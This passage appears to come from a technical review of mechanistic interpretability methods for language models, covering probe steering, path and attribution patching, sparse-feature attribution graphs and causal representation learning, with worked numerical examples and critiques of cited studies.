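From step 1,000, the probes scored at least 0.990 at every model size, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' own answers lagged far behind. The largest model's score rose from 0.524 to 0.909, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Adding the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it worked against the right answer. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that improvement had disappeared by step 16,000. Meanwhile, the latents' component along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold.

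In these data, representations never reliably become causal, although the paper's subtitle states that they become readable "before they become causal". About two of the 48 combinations would have crossed Xun's threshold by chance, so the five exceptions are weak evidence. At step 1,000 a model has learned little, and the probe may be detecting something close to the wording of the prompt. The measurements are also coarse for large models, since a typical random push moved the two largest by about 0.03 logits, while the largest effect anywhere was 0.016. However, stronger pushes made no difference either, and a repeat on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction. The study is good evidence that a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of the effect of pushing along its direction.

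### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive what a direction needs in order to have an effect. They measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it. Let r be a list with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other, and let p be the model's next-token probabilities. Adding a small vector v to latent h changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to h. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, weighted by p. Summing over the concept's tokens gives a covariance, which splits into three factors:

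change in concept's probability ≈ Cov_p(r, Jv) = σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(r) · Corr_p(r, Jv)

The subscript p means that each token counts in proportion to its probability. The capacity, σ_p(Jv), is how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. The responsiveness, σ_p(r), equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's current probability, so it is 0.5 when P is one half and about 0.01 when P is 1 in 10,000. The correlation, called alignment, is high when the push raises the logits of the concept's tokens but not those of unrelated tokens.

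Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They intervened at about 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95% of each model's depth. For each concept, they used two directions, one from a linear probe and the other from the difference between average latents on texts with and without the concept.

Capacity was concentrated in effectively 8 to 13 of several thousand directions in early layers, and 37 to 97 in late ones. Alignment depended heavily on context. In early layers, the best direction for a concept in one text was nearly perpendicular to the best direction for the same concept in another. A direction moved to another text kept less than a tenth of its alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones. Low responsiveness was an obstacle at every depth. At 60% depth, as long as the text stayed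 fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5%.

They then added the difference-of-averages directions in 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarter for each factor. Low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make the added direction suppress the concept it represents. Part of this is true by definition, because for tiny changes the effect equals the product of the three factors. The experiment shows that the formula still works for larger changes and that unfavourable cases are common, with exactly one factor low in 26% to 31% of the cases they kept.

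These findings also limit what we can conclude from Xun's null results. Probe directions had 38% more capacity than random ones, while directions computed as differences between averages had 90% more. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the 128 directions with the most capacity, median steering scores improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Xun pushed only along ordinary probe directions, so another direction for the same variable might have had an effect.

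### Redundancy and self-repair

Ablation can also miss a latent that the model uses. Suppose two heads each write the correct name and either is enough. Removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. The same can happen with all the heads in a layer. In a small model studied in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), removing all eight heads from a single layer left accuracy close to normal when averaged over the layers tested.

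The GPT-2 circuit for names contains several backup heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one of them had a noising effect of only 0.05 in the intact model but 0.31 after they ablated the name movers. Another went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Scores for single heads are therefore a poor guide to a group's effect. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Together, the other 118 heads help while the circuit is intact and favour the wrong name when it is ablated.

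Philosophers call a similar problem preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw seems to make no difference. One solution is to assume that Billy's rock still misses and ask what happens without Suzy's. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) do the equivalent in GPT-2 by holding some later heads at their original values while they patch earlier ones, and averaging over many choices of heads. Holding later heads in place raised the main name movers' score from 0.14 under ordinary noising to 1.16, and lowered the backups' score from 0.74 to 0.60.

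When later components make up for a missing one, researchers speak of self-repair. The term suggests a backup that switches on after damage, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensation is already there in the intact model. In their true/false task, one or two core neurons account for more than half of the model's verdict. They changed the dose λ at these neurons and measured how much each later unit contributed to the right verdict. For most units the result was close to a straight line:

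contribution = own + γλ

A unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −2 contributes −1.5 in the intact model, where λ = 1, and so works against the verdict. Removing the core signal sets λ to 0 and raises the contribution to +0.5. This looks like repair, although the unit follows the same rule throughout. Of 81 units in four models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. But all the units came from a single task and were chosen because their outputs favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and the line holds only between the original value and a full swap. Backup units that do switch on may exist elsewhere.

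Some cancellation happens in ordinary runs too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. The next layer can therefore remove part of an added vector, which may be one reason steering often requires very large vectors. GPT-2 showed no such pattern, so its backup heads need a different explanation.

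Researchers have to change both latents in a pair to find out whether they depend on each other. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) consider a head A whose output feeds a later head B. Patching A lets B recompute its output, and patching B leaves A unchanged, so neither run shows how much B's output would contribute if A had changed. The researchers therefore change A and measure the logit difference twice more, once with B's original output and once with B's output replaced. The smallest GPT-2 has 10,296 pairs of heads, and the number of larger groups grows exponentially, so nobody can test them all.

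Kadu and colleagues ran this test on S-inhibition heads and the name movers they feed. Changing the S-inhibition head altered the effect of the name mover's output by a median of only 2.6%, and the changes were also small when they repeated the test on 24 new prompts. An S-inhibition head strongly affects which name the name mover writes, but a given name mover output has nearly the same effect on the logits whatever the S-inhibition head does.

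## Tracing links from one feature to another

When an S-inhibition head changes what a name mover writes, one latent affects another. Ordinary activation patching can't isolate this link, because a change to the S-inhibition head reaches every later layer and the logits reflect all the consequences together. Path patching sends the change to one chosen receiver. To find out whether head A acts on a later head B, a researcher does the following:

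1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and save the output of every head and feed-forward block.
2. Run the clean prompt again, setting A to its corrupted value and holding every other component except B at its clean value. Save what B now outputs.
3. Run the clean prompt once more with B set to that saved output, let everything after B recompute, and compare the logit difference with the original one.

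Step 2 gives the direct effect of A on B, and step 3 gives the part of that effect that matters for the answer. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) used this procedure on syllogisms to trace an important head in layer 11 back to four heads in layers 5 to 7. Their attention patterns confirmed that these four were induction heads.

Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B receives A's signal and boosts or dampens it. Patching A or B changes the output in both cases, but only the second has a direct path from A to the output.

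Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each appearance its own copy produces

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

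A researcher can now feed the corrupted input to x₃ alone to test the path through both layers. Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, and x changes from 1 to 0. The output starts at 3² + 2 + 1 = 12. Changing only x₃ lowers it to 1² + 2 + 1 = 4, a drop of 8. Changing x₂, x₁ or x₀ alone lowers it by 5, 2 or 1. These effects sum to 16, but changing all four copies together lowers the output by only 12. The effects of separate paths therefore need not sum to their combined effect, for the same reason that noising and denoising can give different results.

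The researchers used this to test the standard account of induction heads, which complete a repeated sequence such as "Nathan … N" with "athan". On this account, a head in the first layer marks each position with the token that came before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token there. In a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks, the researchers kept only the paths in this account and fed other text to all the other paths into the induction heads. The account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on prediction loss, where 0% means doing no better than cutting off the heads. Adding paths through the other first-layer heads, restricted to the relevant tokens, raised this to 48.6%. About half of the effect therefore ran along links outside the improved account, even though induction heads are among the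 best-understood mechanisms in transformers.

### Estimating many links at once

Every path patch requires new runs of the model, and the number of possible links is enormous. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching replaces the separate experiments with a derivative. If a latent has value a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, and m is the output measure, then

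estimated effect = (a′ − a)ᵀ ∂m/∂a

with the derivative taken on the clean run. One run on each prompt and one backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, give this estimate for every latent in the model.

To estimate a link's effect, the researcher multiplies the change in the sender's output by the derivative of the measure m with respect to the receiver's input. The measure can be the activation of another latent instead of a logit difference. One backward pass then gives estimates of the effects of all earlier latents on that latent.

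The formula assumes that the output changes in a straight line as a moves to a′. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

true effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m with respect to a. The largest errors come from curvature in the layers after the patched latent, so looking at that latent's own nonlinearity doesn't reveal them.

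Attention can cause very large errors in derivative-based estimates. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and gives the first a score 5 points higher than the second, so the first has a weight of 0.993. On the corrupted prompt, the first position's score is 5 points below the second's, and its weight is 0.007. The weight changes by −0.987, but the derivative predicts a change of only −0.066 because the softmax is almost flat at the starting point. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed many important queries and keys for this reason. It can also miss a latent whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a small error in one of them can bring the estimated sum close to zero. Kramár and colleagues reduce the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly before using derivatives, and the second by repeating the estimate while blocking one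 layer's gradient at a time.

The accuracy of these estimates depends on the task. Zhang and Wang compared estimated effects with the effects of real patches in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th in the names task by its true effect but 27th by the estimate. A correction that uses second derivatives at five points between a and a′ cut the error for this task from 18% to 3%. It helped much less with factual recall, where errors of 32% to 64% remained.

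Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, had more success with facts by learning the errors from examples. The estimate for a given component tends to be off by a similar amount on every prompt of the same task, so they made real patches on some prompts and used the results to correct the estimates for the rest. This cut the error in each component's estimated average effect on factual completion by 75% to 79%, though a component's average effect can still differ greatly from its effect on a single prompt.

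Attribution patching can be less accurate for links than for single components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that estimated link effects accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were about twice as large. Attribution patching is therefore best used to shortlist links for testing with actual patching.

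### Graphs over learned features

The studies above mostly used attention heads as nodes. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built graphs from learned features instead. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small model. They also added a node for the error term, the part of each activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The features, the error term and a constant add up to exactly the original activation, so using the features and error term as nodes doesn't change what the model computes.

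The team estimated each node's effect by averaging derivatives at ten points between its two values, which is more accurate than using a single derivative. They kept nodes with effects above a threshold, then did the same for links. A link's weight estimates how much the source changes the output through the target.

They tested the method on subject-verb agreement. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb form, but when the nodes were neurons, it took about 1,500 to account for half. Arora and colleagues later called this kind of comparison unfair to neurons. The error terms also help keep the number of nodes small, because one error node can hold everything the features missed in a latent. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

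For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", researchers examined a circuit of 86 nodes. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb forms. Others detect the end of the clause "that the managers like" and carry the subject's number to that position, where the model predicts the next verb. The circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, because the researchers chose a high threshold to keep it readable. This score also tests only the nodes, since the researchers ablated every node outside the circuit but did not cut the links between the remaining nodes that the circuit leaves out.

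Another experiment used feature labels to change a model's behavior. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. It identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time on balanced data. After the researchers ablated the features that a person had judged irrelevant to profession, such as those for gender, accuracy rose to 88.5%. This result supports the feature labels, but again not the causal links between features.

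### How an attribution graph works

Between two autoencoder features in different layers there is usually a feed-forward layer, whose response to one feature depends on all its other inputs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, remove this obstacle with transcoders, which imitate the feed-forward layers with sparse features. Theirs are cross-layer transcoders. A feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one:

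a(k) = JumpReLU(W_enc(k) x(k))

ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) a(k), summed over all layers k up to l

Here x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, a(k) is the list of feature activations at that layer, and ŷ(l) is the approximation of feed-forward layer l's output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise outputs zero.

Substituting these features for all the feed-forward layers gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement with 10 million features had the same most likely next token as the original in half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that were easy for the original to predict. That isn't close enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a separate *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add the transcoders' reconstruction errors as constants. They also freeze the attention weights and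 the denominators of the normalisation step, which rescales each vector, at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the original's activations and logits on that prompt exactly. Because the error terms make up any difference, this would happen even with poor transcoders, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

With attention and normalisation frozen, the route from one feature's output to another's input consists only of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The weight of the edge from source s to target t is

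A(s→t) = a_s · Σ d_s(l)ᵀ J(l) e_t

where a_s is the source's activation, d_s(l) the direction it adds at layer l, and e_t the direction the target reads. The sum runs over the layers from the source's up to the one before the target's. J(l) is the matrix that carries a vector from layer l at the source's position to the target's layer and position, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

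Suppose a source has an activation of 2 and only one attention head connects its position to the target's. The head gives the source's position an attention weight of 0.5. The head's other matrices transform the source's direction, and the dot product of the result with the target's reading direction is 1.2. The edge weight is then 2 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2. The weights of all the edges into a target add up to its input, which is its value before JumpReLU.

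A graph has four kinds of nodes: active features, the starting vectors of the prompt's tokens, error nodes and output logits. No arrows lead into error nodes, so tracing backwards stops there. For a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

Computing a graph takes one backward pass per target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used single-layer transcoders on the Qwen-3 models and limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. Each graph took from a few seconds to a minute or two to compute.

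### Pruning and checking the graph

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge weight and rescale the edges into every node so that they sum to 1. If M is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length is

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Because M ignores signs, two paths that cancel each other count as two strong influences, so pruning may keep a node whose net effect is close to zero.

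The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates this step with language models, but it groups features without using their layers, their positions or the arrows between them.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it gives only hypotheses about the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested these hypotheses on 20 prompts by ablating every graph feature in the original model and recording how later features changed. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. This is good evidence that the graphs contain real information about the model, but the test was lenient. Attention weights stayed frozen during the interventions, and the method nearly guarantees that an intervention will confirm a direct edge, because the intervention measures the same fixed product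 of directions that defines the edge. So if a graph shows A → B → C, the change in C is the informative result of suppressing A.

When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The local replacement model's predictions got worse over further layers, especially for the size of the effects.

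The choice of transcoder also affects which links look direct. For an analogy about Zagreb and Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders gave a path through seven "Copenhagen" features in successive layers. Cross-layer transcoders replaced these with features in layer 1 that write to all later layers. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model passes the information step by step, the shorter graph has the wrong causal structure.

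### What freezing attention leaves out

A frozen attention weight shows that information moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended there. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model with induction heads predicts "Sally" because the earlier "Sally" followed "Aunt". The graph for this prompt from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but it doesn't show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

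Freezing the attention weights sometimes loses little. For the tasks in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), replacing a whole latent still had 90% of its effect on average with the weights frozen. But such an average can't be relied on for a prompt like the one about Aunt Sally, where the main task is choosing the right position.

### When an edge weight understates an effect

The edges into a feature add up to its input, but later features receive its output, and removing a source can change that output by more than the source's edge weight. The source above has an edge weight of 1.2. If the target's total input is 1.5 and its threshold is 1.0, the target is on and outputs 1.5. Removing the source lowers the input to 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the output drops by 1.5 to zero.

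The gap between a source's edge weight and the effect of removing it can be larger. Removing a source with an edge weight of 0.6 would leave the target with an input of 0.9, which also switches it off, so the output would fall by 1.5, two and a half times the edge weight. Removing a source with a weight of 0.4 would leave an input of 1.1, and the output would fall by only 0.4. If the threshold were zero, as with an ordinary ReLU, removing the source with a weight of 1.2 would lower the output from 1.5 to 0.3, a drop equal to the edge weight.

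Inactive features can matter too. Suppose another feature has an input of 0.9, including −0.3 from the source, and the same threshold of 1.0. Removing the source raises its input to 1.2 and switches it on. An ordinary attribution graph omits this feature because it shows only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known names suppress features that represent being unable to answer. They found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

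In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often such crossings occur, using five public pairs of TopK autoencoders on small Pythia models. Each pair covers two neighbouring layers. The autoencoders keep the 16 or 32 highest-scoring of 32,768 features, so the threshold is the score of the lowest-scoring feature kept. At 512 text positions, Li set each active feature in the earlier layer to zero in turn and compared the actual changes in the later layer's features with two predictions. The standard attribution graph adds the predicted changes only to the features that were already active. Li's "margin graph" adds them to every feature's score and then selects the top features again.

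Removing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. On the main pair of autoencoders, the standard graph had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Redoing the selection after the removal reduced the error to 0.121. On a pair of ReLU autoencoders, where features turn on and off gradually, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Its error for TopK was also low, at 0.02 or less, when Li weakened a feature by 10% instead of removing it.

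A second test gave the opposite ranking. Li put each graph's predicted features back into the model and checked how well they predicted the change in its preference for the right verb form. The standard graph's average error was 0.146 logits and the margin graph's was 0.285, which was worse than predicting no change (0.237). The ranking reversed because the model has no TopK step. When one feature replaces another in the autoencoder, the reconstruction jumps, while the model's own latent changes much less. The reconstruction error makes up the difference, but the test held that error at its old value. A feature can therefore switch off in the autoencoder while the model itself hardly changes.

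An edge weight should be read as part of a breakdown of the target's input on one run. It's a good guide to the effect of slightly weakening the source, but rerunning the model is a safer way to find the effect of removing it. On the graphics processor Li used, rerunning the model for 48 interventions at one position took less than a third as long as computing the margin graph. Li's results may not apply to the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, since Li tested neither transcoders nor JumpReLU. With JumpReLU, each feature has its own fixed threshold, so stronger features can't displace it, but its output still jumps at the threshold.

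The cutoff also partly explains why two teams can get different graphs from the same model. Li trained autoencoders from different random starts and rewrote the features of one as combinations of features from another. This recovered 85% of a graph using all of the other autoencoder's features, but 47% using only its active ones. Most of the lost part involved features just below the cutoff.

### From Dallas to Austin

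In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised that Dallas and Austin go together in such sentences.

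In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote a group of features that the researchers labelled "say Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "say Austin". The Dallas features also promote "say Austin" without going through the Texas features.

The researchers fixed their labels and groups before testing them in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged.

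A swap experiment gave stronger evidence. The team replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and found the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". A later part of the model must take the state as input and produce its capital. This result doesn't depend on the accuracy of the graph's edge weights, because it comes from the original model's output.

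The swap does not measure how much the two-step route contributes on an ordinary run compared with the shortcut. The interventions were also strong. To suppress a group, the researchers set its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, and replacing Texas with places that aren't US states sometimes took even larger activations. Arora and colleagues' neuron experiments on a similar question in Llama 3.1 8B independently support the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas prompt as a successful example, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

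## Learning a concept graph from recorded activations

Attribution graphs use a language model's weights to explain one prompt at a time. Researchers also look for graphs that hold across many texts, without using the weights. They record the model's latents on hundreds of prompts or millions of tokens and fit a statistical model to the recordings. In the statistical model, hidden variables, usually labelled "concepts", affect one another, and the coefficients of these effects become the graph's arrows.

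The theory behind this is causal representation learning, a field that got its name in 2021. It assumes that hidden variables c produce the observations x through an unknown function g, the "mixing":

x = g(c)

The positions and colours of objects, for example, are hidden variables that produce the pixels of a photograph. The aim is to recover the hidden variables, and the causal graph among them, from the observations. The data do not determine the variables' order or units, so researchers count a method as successful if it recovers the variables up to reordering and rescaling.

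### Why recordings alone are not enough

Suppose an encoder r and a decoder q reconstruct x perfectly. Take any invertible function a, add its inverse to the end of the encoder, and add a itself to the start of the decoder. The two cancel:

q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

The new pair reconstructs x equally well, but its hidden variables may be completely different. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give an example in which one solution has separate variables for speech and music, and another, equally good, blends them. The arrows change along with the variables, as they did when rotating two axes turned a graph of four arrows into one of eight.

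Requiring the variables to be statistically independent doesn't always help. If two independent variables have Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions with equal variance, rotating the axes gives two new variables that are also independent and Gaussian with the same variance, so the two pairs can't be told apart with any amount of data. With other distributions, a rotation can be detected. Under the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, the probability density at a point depends on the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. Rotating the point (1, 0) by 45 degrees raises that sum from 1 to about 1.41, which lowers the density.

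Text also may not determine the hidden variables. In *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024), a language model learns from programs that move a robot around a grid. Its training text includes only the start, the end and the commands. Suppose a program consists of "put marker" and "turn right". The robot might put down a marker and then turn. Alternatively, "put marker" might make it jump to a random place, and "turn right" might make it jump back, put down a marker and turn. The text would be the same in both cases, but the robot's position between the two commands could differ.

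Methods for causal representation learning therefore need extra information. Some use pairs of observations that differ in only a few hidden variables. Others use the order of events in time, or several datasets in which the causal links have different strengths. A theorem typically guarantees that each method recovers the hidden variables, given unlimited data and certain assumptions.

These guarantees can fail even in simple settings. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, photographed a light source through two polarising filters. The hidden causes were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters, all set by the researchers. They tested one method from each of three families, and none consistently recovered the causes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one method scored 0.891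 on noise-free simulated images but 0.285 on the real photographs. It also returned very different graphs in each of five runs. An ordinary model trained with the right answers could recover all five causes from the photographs, so the information was there. A language model's activations have no camera noise, but nobody knows their true concepts, so a similar failure would be hard to notice.

### Recovering concepts from pairs of texts

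Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs. Their example is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The tone, colour and texture change, while the shape and the object stay the same. The researchers assume that the final-layer latent z is a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac, so the difference between two latents depends only on the concepts that changed:

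δz = A δc

A sparse shift autoencoder encodes and decodes these differences instead of the latents. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of non-zero entries in the code below a limit β. In practice, it limits the sum of the entries' absolute values instead, which is easier to optimise.

The researchers prove that when the limit is set to the true average number of changes, the code equals the true changes up to order and scale, because any other linear remixing would spread the changes over more entries. Without the limit, the code equals them only up to an arbitrary linear remixing. The proof requires the varying concepts to have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than the latent has dimensions. The pairs must also be diverse enough that, for every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged together include changes in all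 the others. If sentiment and topic always change together, no method of this kind can separate them.

The new method beat ordinary sparse autoencoders by the most on a small set of word pairs with two correlated concepts, only one of which changed in each pair. Its codes had an average correlation of 0.905 with the true concepts, compared with 0.576 for the best ordinary autoencoder and 0.775 for a linear probe trained on labels. The advantage nearly vanished on texts about refusal, at 0.623 against 0.612. Real text is harder because nobody knows the true number of changes or whether the pairs are diverse enough. When the code had more dimensions than there were concepts, the correlation dropped substantially but steering became more accurate, so accurate steering is poor evidence that a direction matches a single concept.

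### Adding arrows between tokens

Sparse shift autoencoders find concepts but no arrows between them. To get arrows, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use the order of the tokens. Let x_t be the latent at token t in one layer, and z_t the list of concept values there. Their model is

x_t = A z_t

z_t = B₁z_(t−1) + B₂z_(t−2) + … + M z_t + ε_t

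The matrices B hold the effects of concepts at earlier tokens, and M holds the effects between concepts at the same token. If the coefficient from "nationality" at the previous token to "product" at the current token is 0.8, a nationality value of 2 adds 1.6 to the product value. The effects in M must not form a loop. The noise ε_t stands for everything else that affects the concepts, and its entries must be independent of one another and across tokens.

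Training fits a linear encoder and decoder together with the matrices. It computes the estimated noise by subtracting all the modelled effects from the concept values:

ε̂_t = ẑ_t − M̂ẑ_t − B̂₁ẑ_(t−1) − B̂₂ẑ_(t−2) − …

loss = reconstruction error + α‖ε̂‖₁ + β(‖B̂‖₁ + ‖M̂‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The α term treats the noise as Laplace-distributed, which gives the concepts preferred axes for the reason above. The β term removes arrows that contribute little.

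The theorem that the fit recovers the right concepts and arrows, up to order and scale, needs four more assumptions:

- Every combination of concept values is possible, and their probabilities vary smoothly.
- Earlier concept values change the distribution of later ones in enough different ways.
- The graph is sparse. If two concepts directly depend on each other, each must also have a neighbour that the other lacks.
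- Two connected concepts at the same token never have exactly the same causes at earlier tokens.

The first of these doesn't strictly hold for Laplace noise, because of its sharp peak. Song and colleagues used this noise in their synthetic tests, and recovery still worked. With three concepts and about 51 million samples, the estimated matrices closely matched the true ones. But the researchers had fixed the causal order of concepts at the same token, so this test shows that the method can find the strengths of the arrows in M, not whether it can find their directions. With up to 1,024 concepts, the recovered concepts had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. An earlier non-linear method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, which is the main reason for using a linear model.

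The researchers then trained the model on 50 million tokens of recordings from Pythia-160M. They used 3,072 concepts and delays of up to 20 tokens, and for each pair of concepts they kept the largest coefficient across the delays. Each latent has only 768 numbers, fewer than the number of concepts, so A isn't invertible in the ordinary sense. The researchers argue that one can still recover the concepts if few are active at once, as with sparse autoencoders.

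One check used texts with a known pattern, such as court documents that begin with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED". The researchers divided the coefficient for the expected arrow by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The result was 19.95 for legal text, 8.63 for XML files and 2.66 for emails, while a regression on ordinary autoencoder features scored below 1 on all three. This measure favours the new method because its sparsity penalty pushes most coefficients towards zero, which shrinks the standard deviation. The regression, as the paper describes it, had no such penalty.

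The largest delayed effects included those from nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them (0.81) and from words like "senate" and "military" to formal verbs such as "deny" (0.99). Effects at the same token were weaker, such as the one from months to full dates (0.02).

The labels on these arrows are less consistent than the theorem might suggest. Concept 2592 stands for a geographical location in one arrow, "decision" and "observance" in another, and "research", "magazine" and "module" in three more. The researchers describe the arrow from concept 1657 to concept 1124 as linking formal keywords to objective adjectives, but the reverse arrow as linking text-encoding labels to tags such as "!DOCTYPE". A concept can be mathematically unique and still have no single meaning, and a reader who saw only one of these arrows would not notice the inconsistency.

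### The story experiment

Chen, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, use several datasets, or "environments", instead of token order. Their method, CREATOR, assumes that the mixing and the set of arrows are the same in all environments while the strengths of the arrows differ. It proceeds in steps:

1. Find a combination of the observed numbers that is independent, in every environment, of what remains after subtracting its best linear prediction of the data. This combination is a concept without causes among the others.
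2. Remove its influence and repeat, which puts the concepts in causal order.
3. Delete unnecessary arrows by checking how the coefficients vary across environments.
4. Use the remaining graph to separate the concepts further.

The first step requires non-Gaussian noise. With Gaussian variables, the remainder after a linear prediction is always independent of the predictor, so every combination would pass the test.

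To try this on language models, the researchers had GPT-4 and DeepSeek write stories in the style of news, fairy tales and plain text. Each story had a background, a condition and an ending. By common sense, the graph should have an arrow from the background to the condition, and arrows from both to the ending. The researchers fed the stories to six language models and applied CREATOR to the last hidden states. They identified each recovered concept by comparing it with keywords that a language model had extracted from each part of the story.

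CREATOR got 15 of the 18 expected arrows right, including all three in half of the models. LiNGCReL, an earlier method, got 8. A method that always drew all three arrows in a random causal order would get 9 right on average, so LiNGCReL did about as well as chance and CREATOR did clearly better. But the expected graph has an arrow between every pair of concepts, so the experiment can't show whether a method draws too many.

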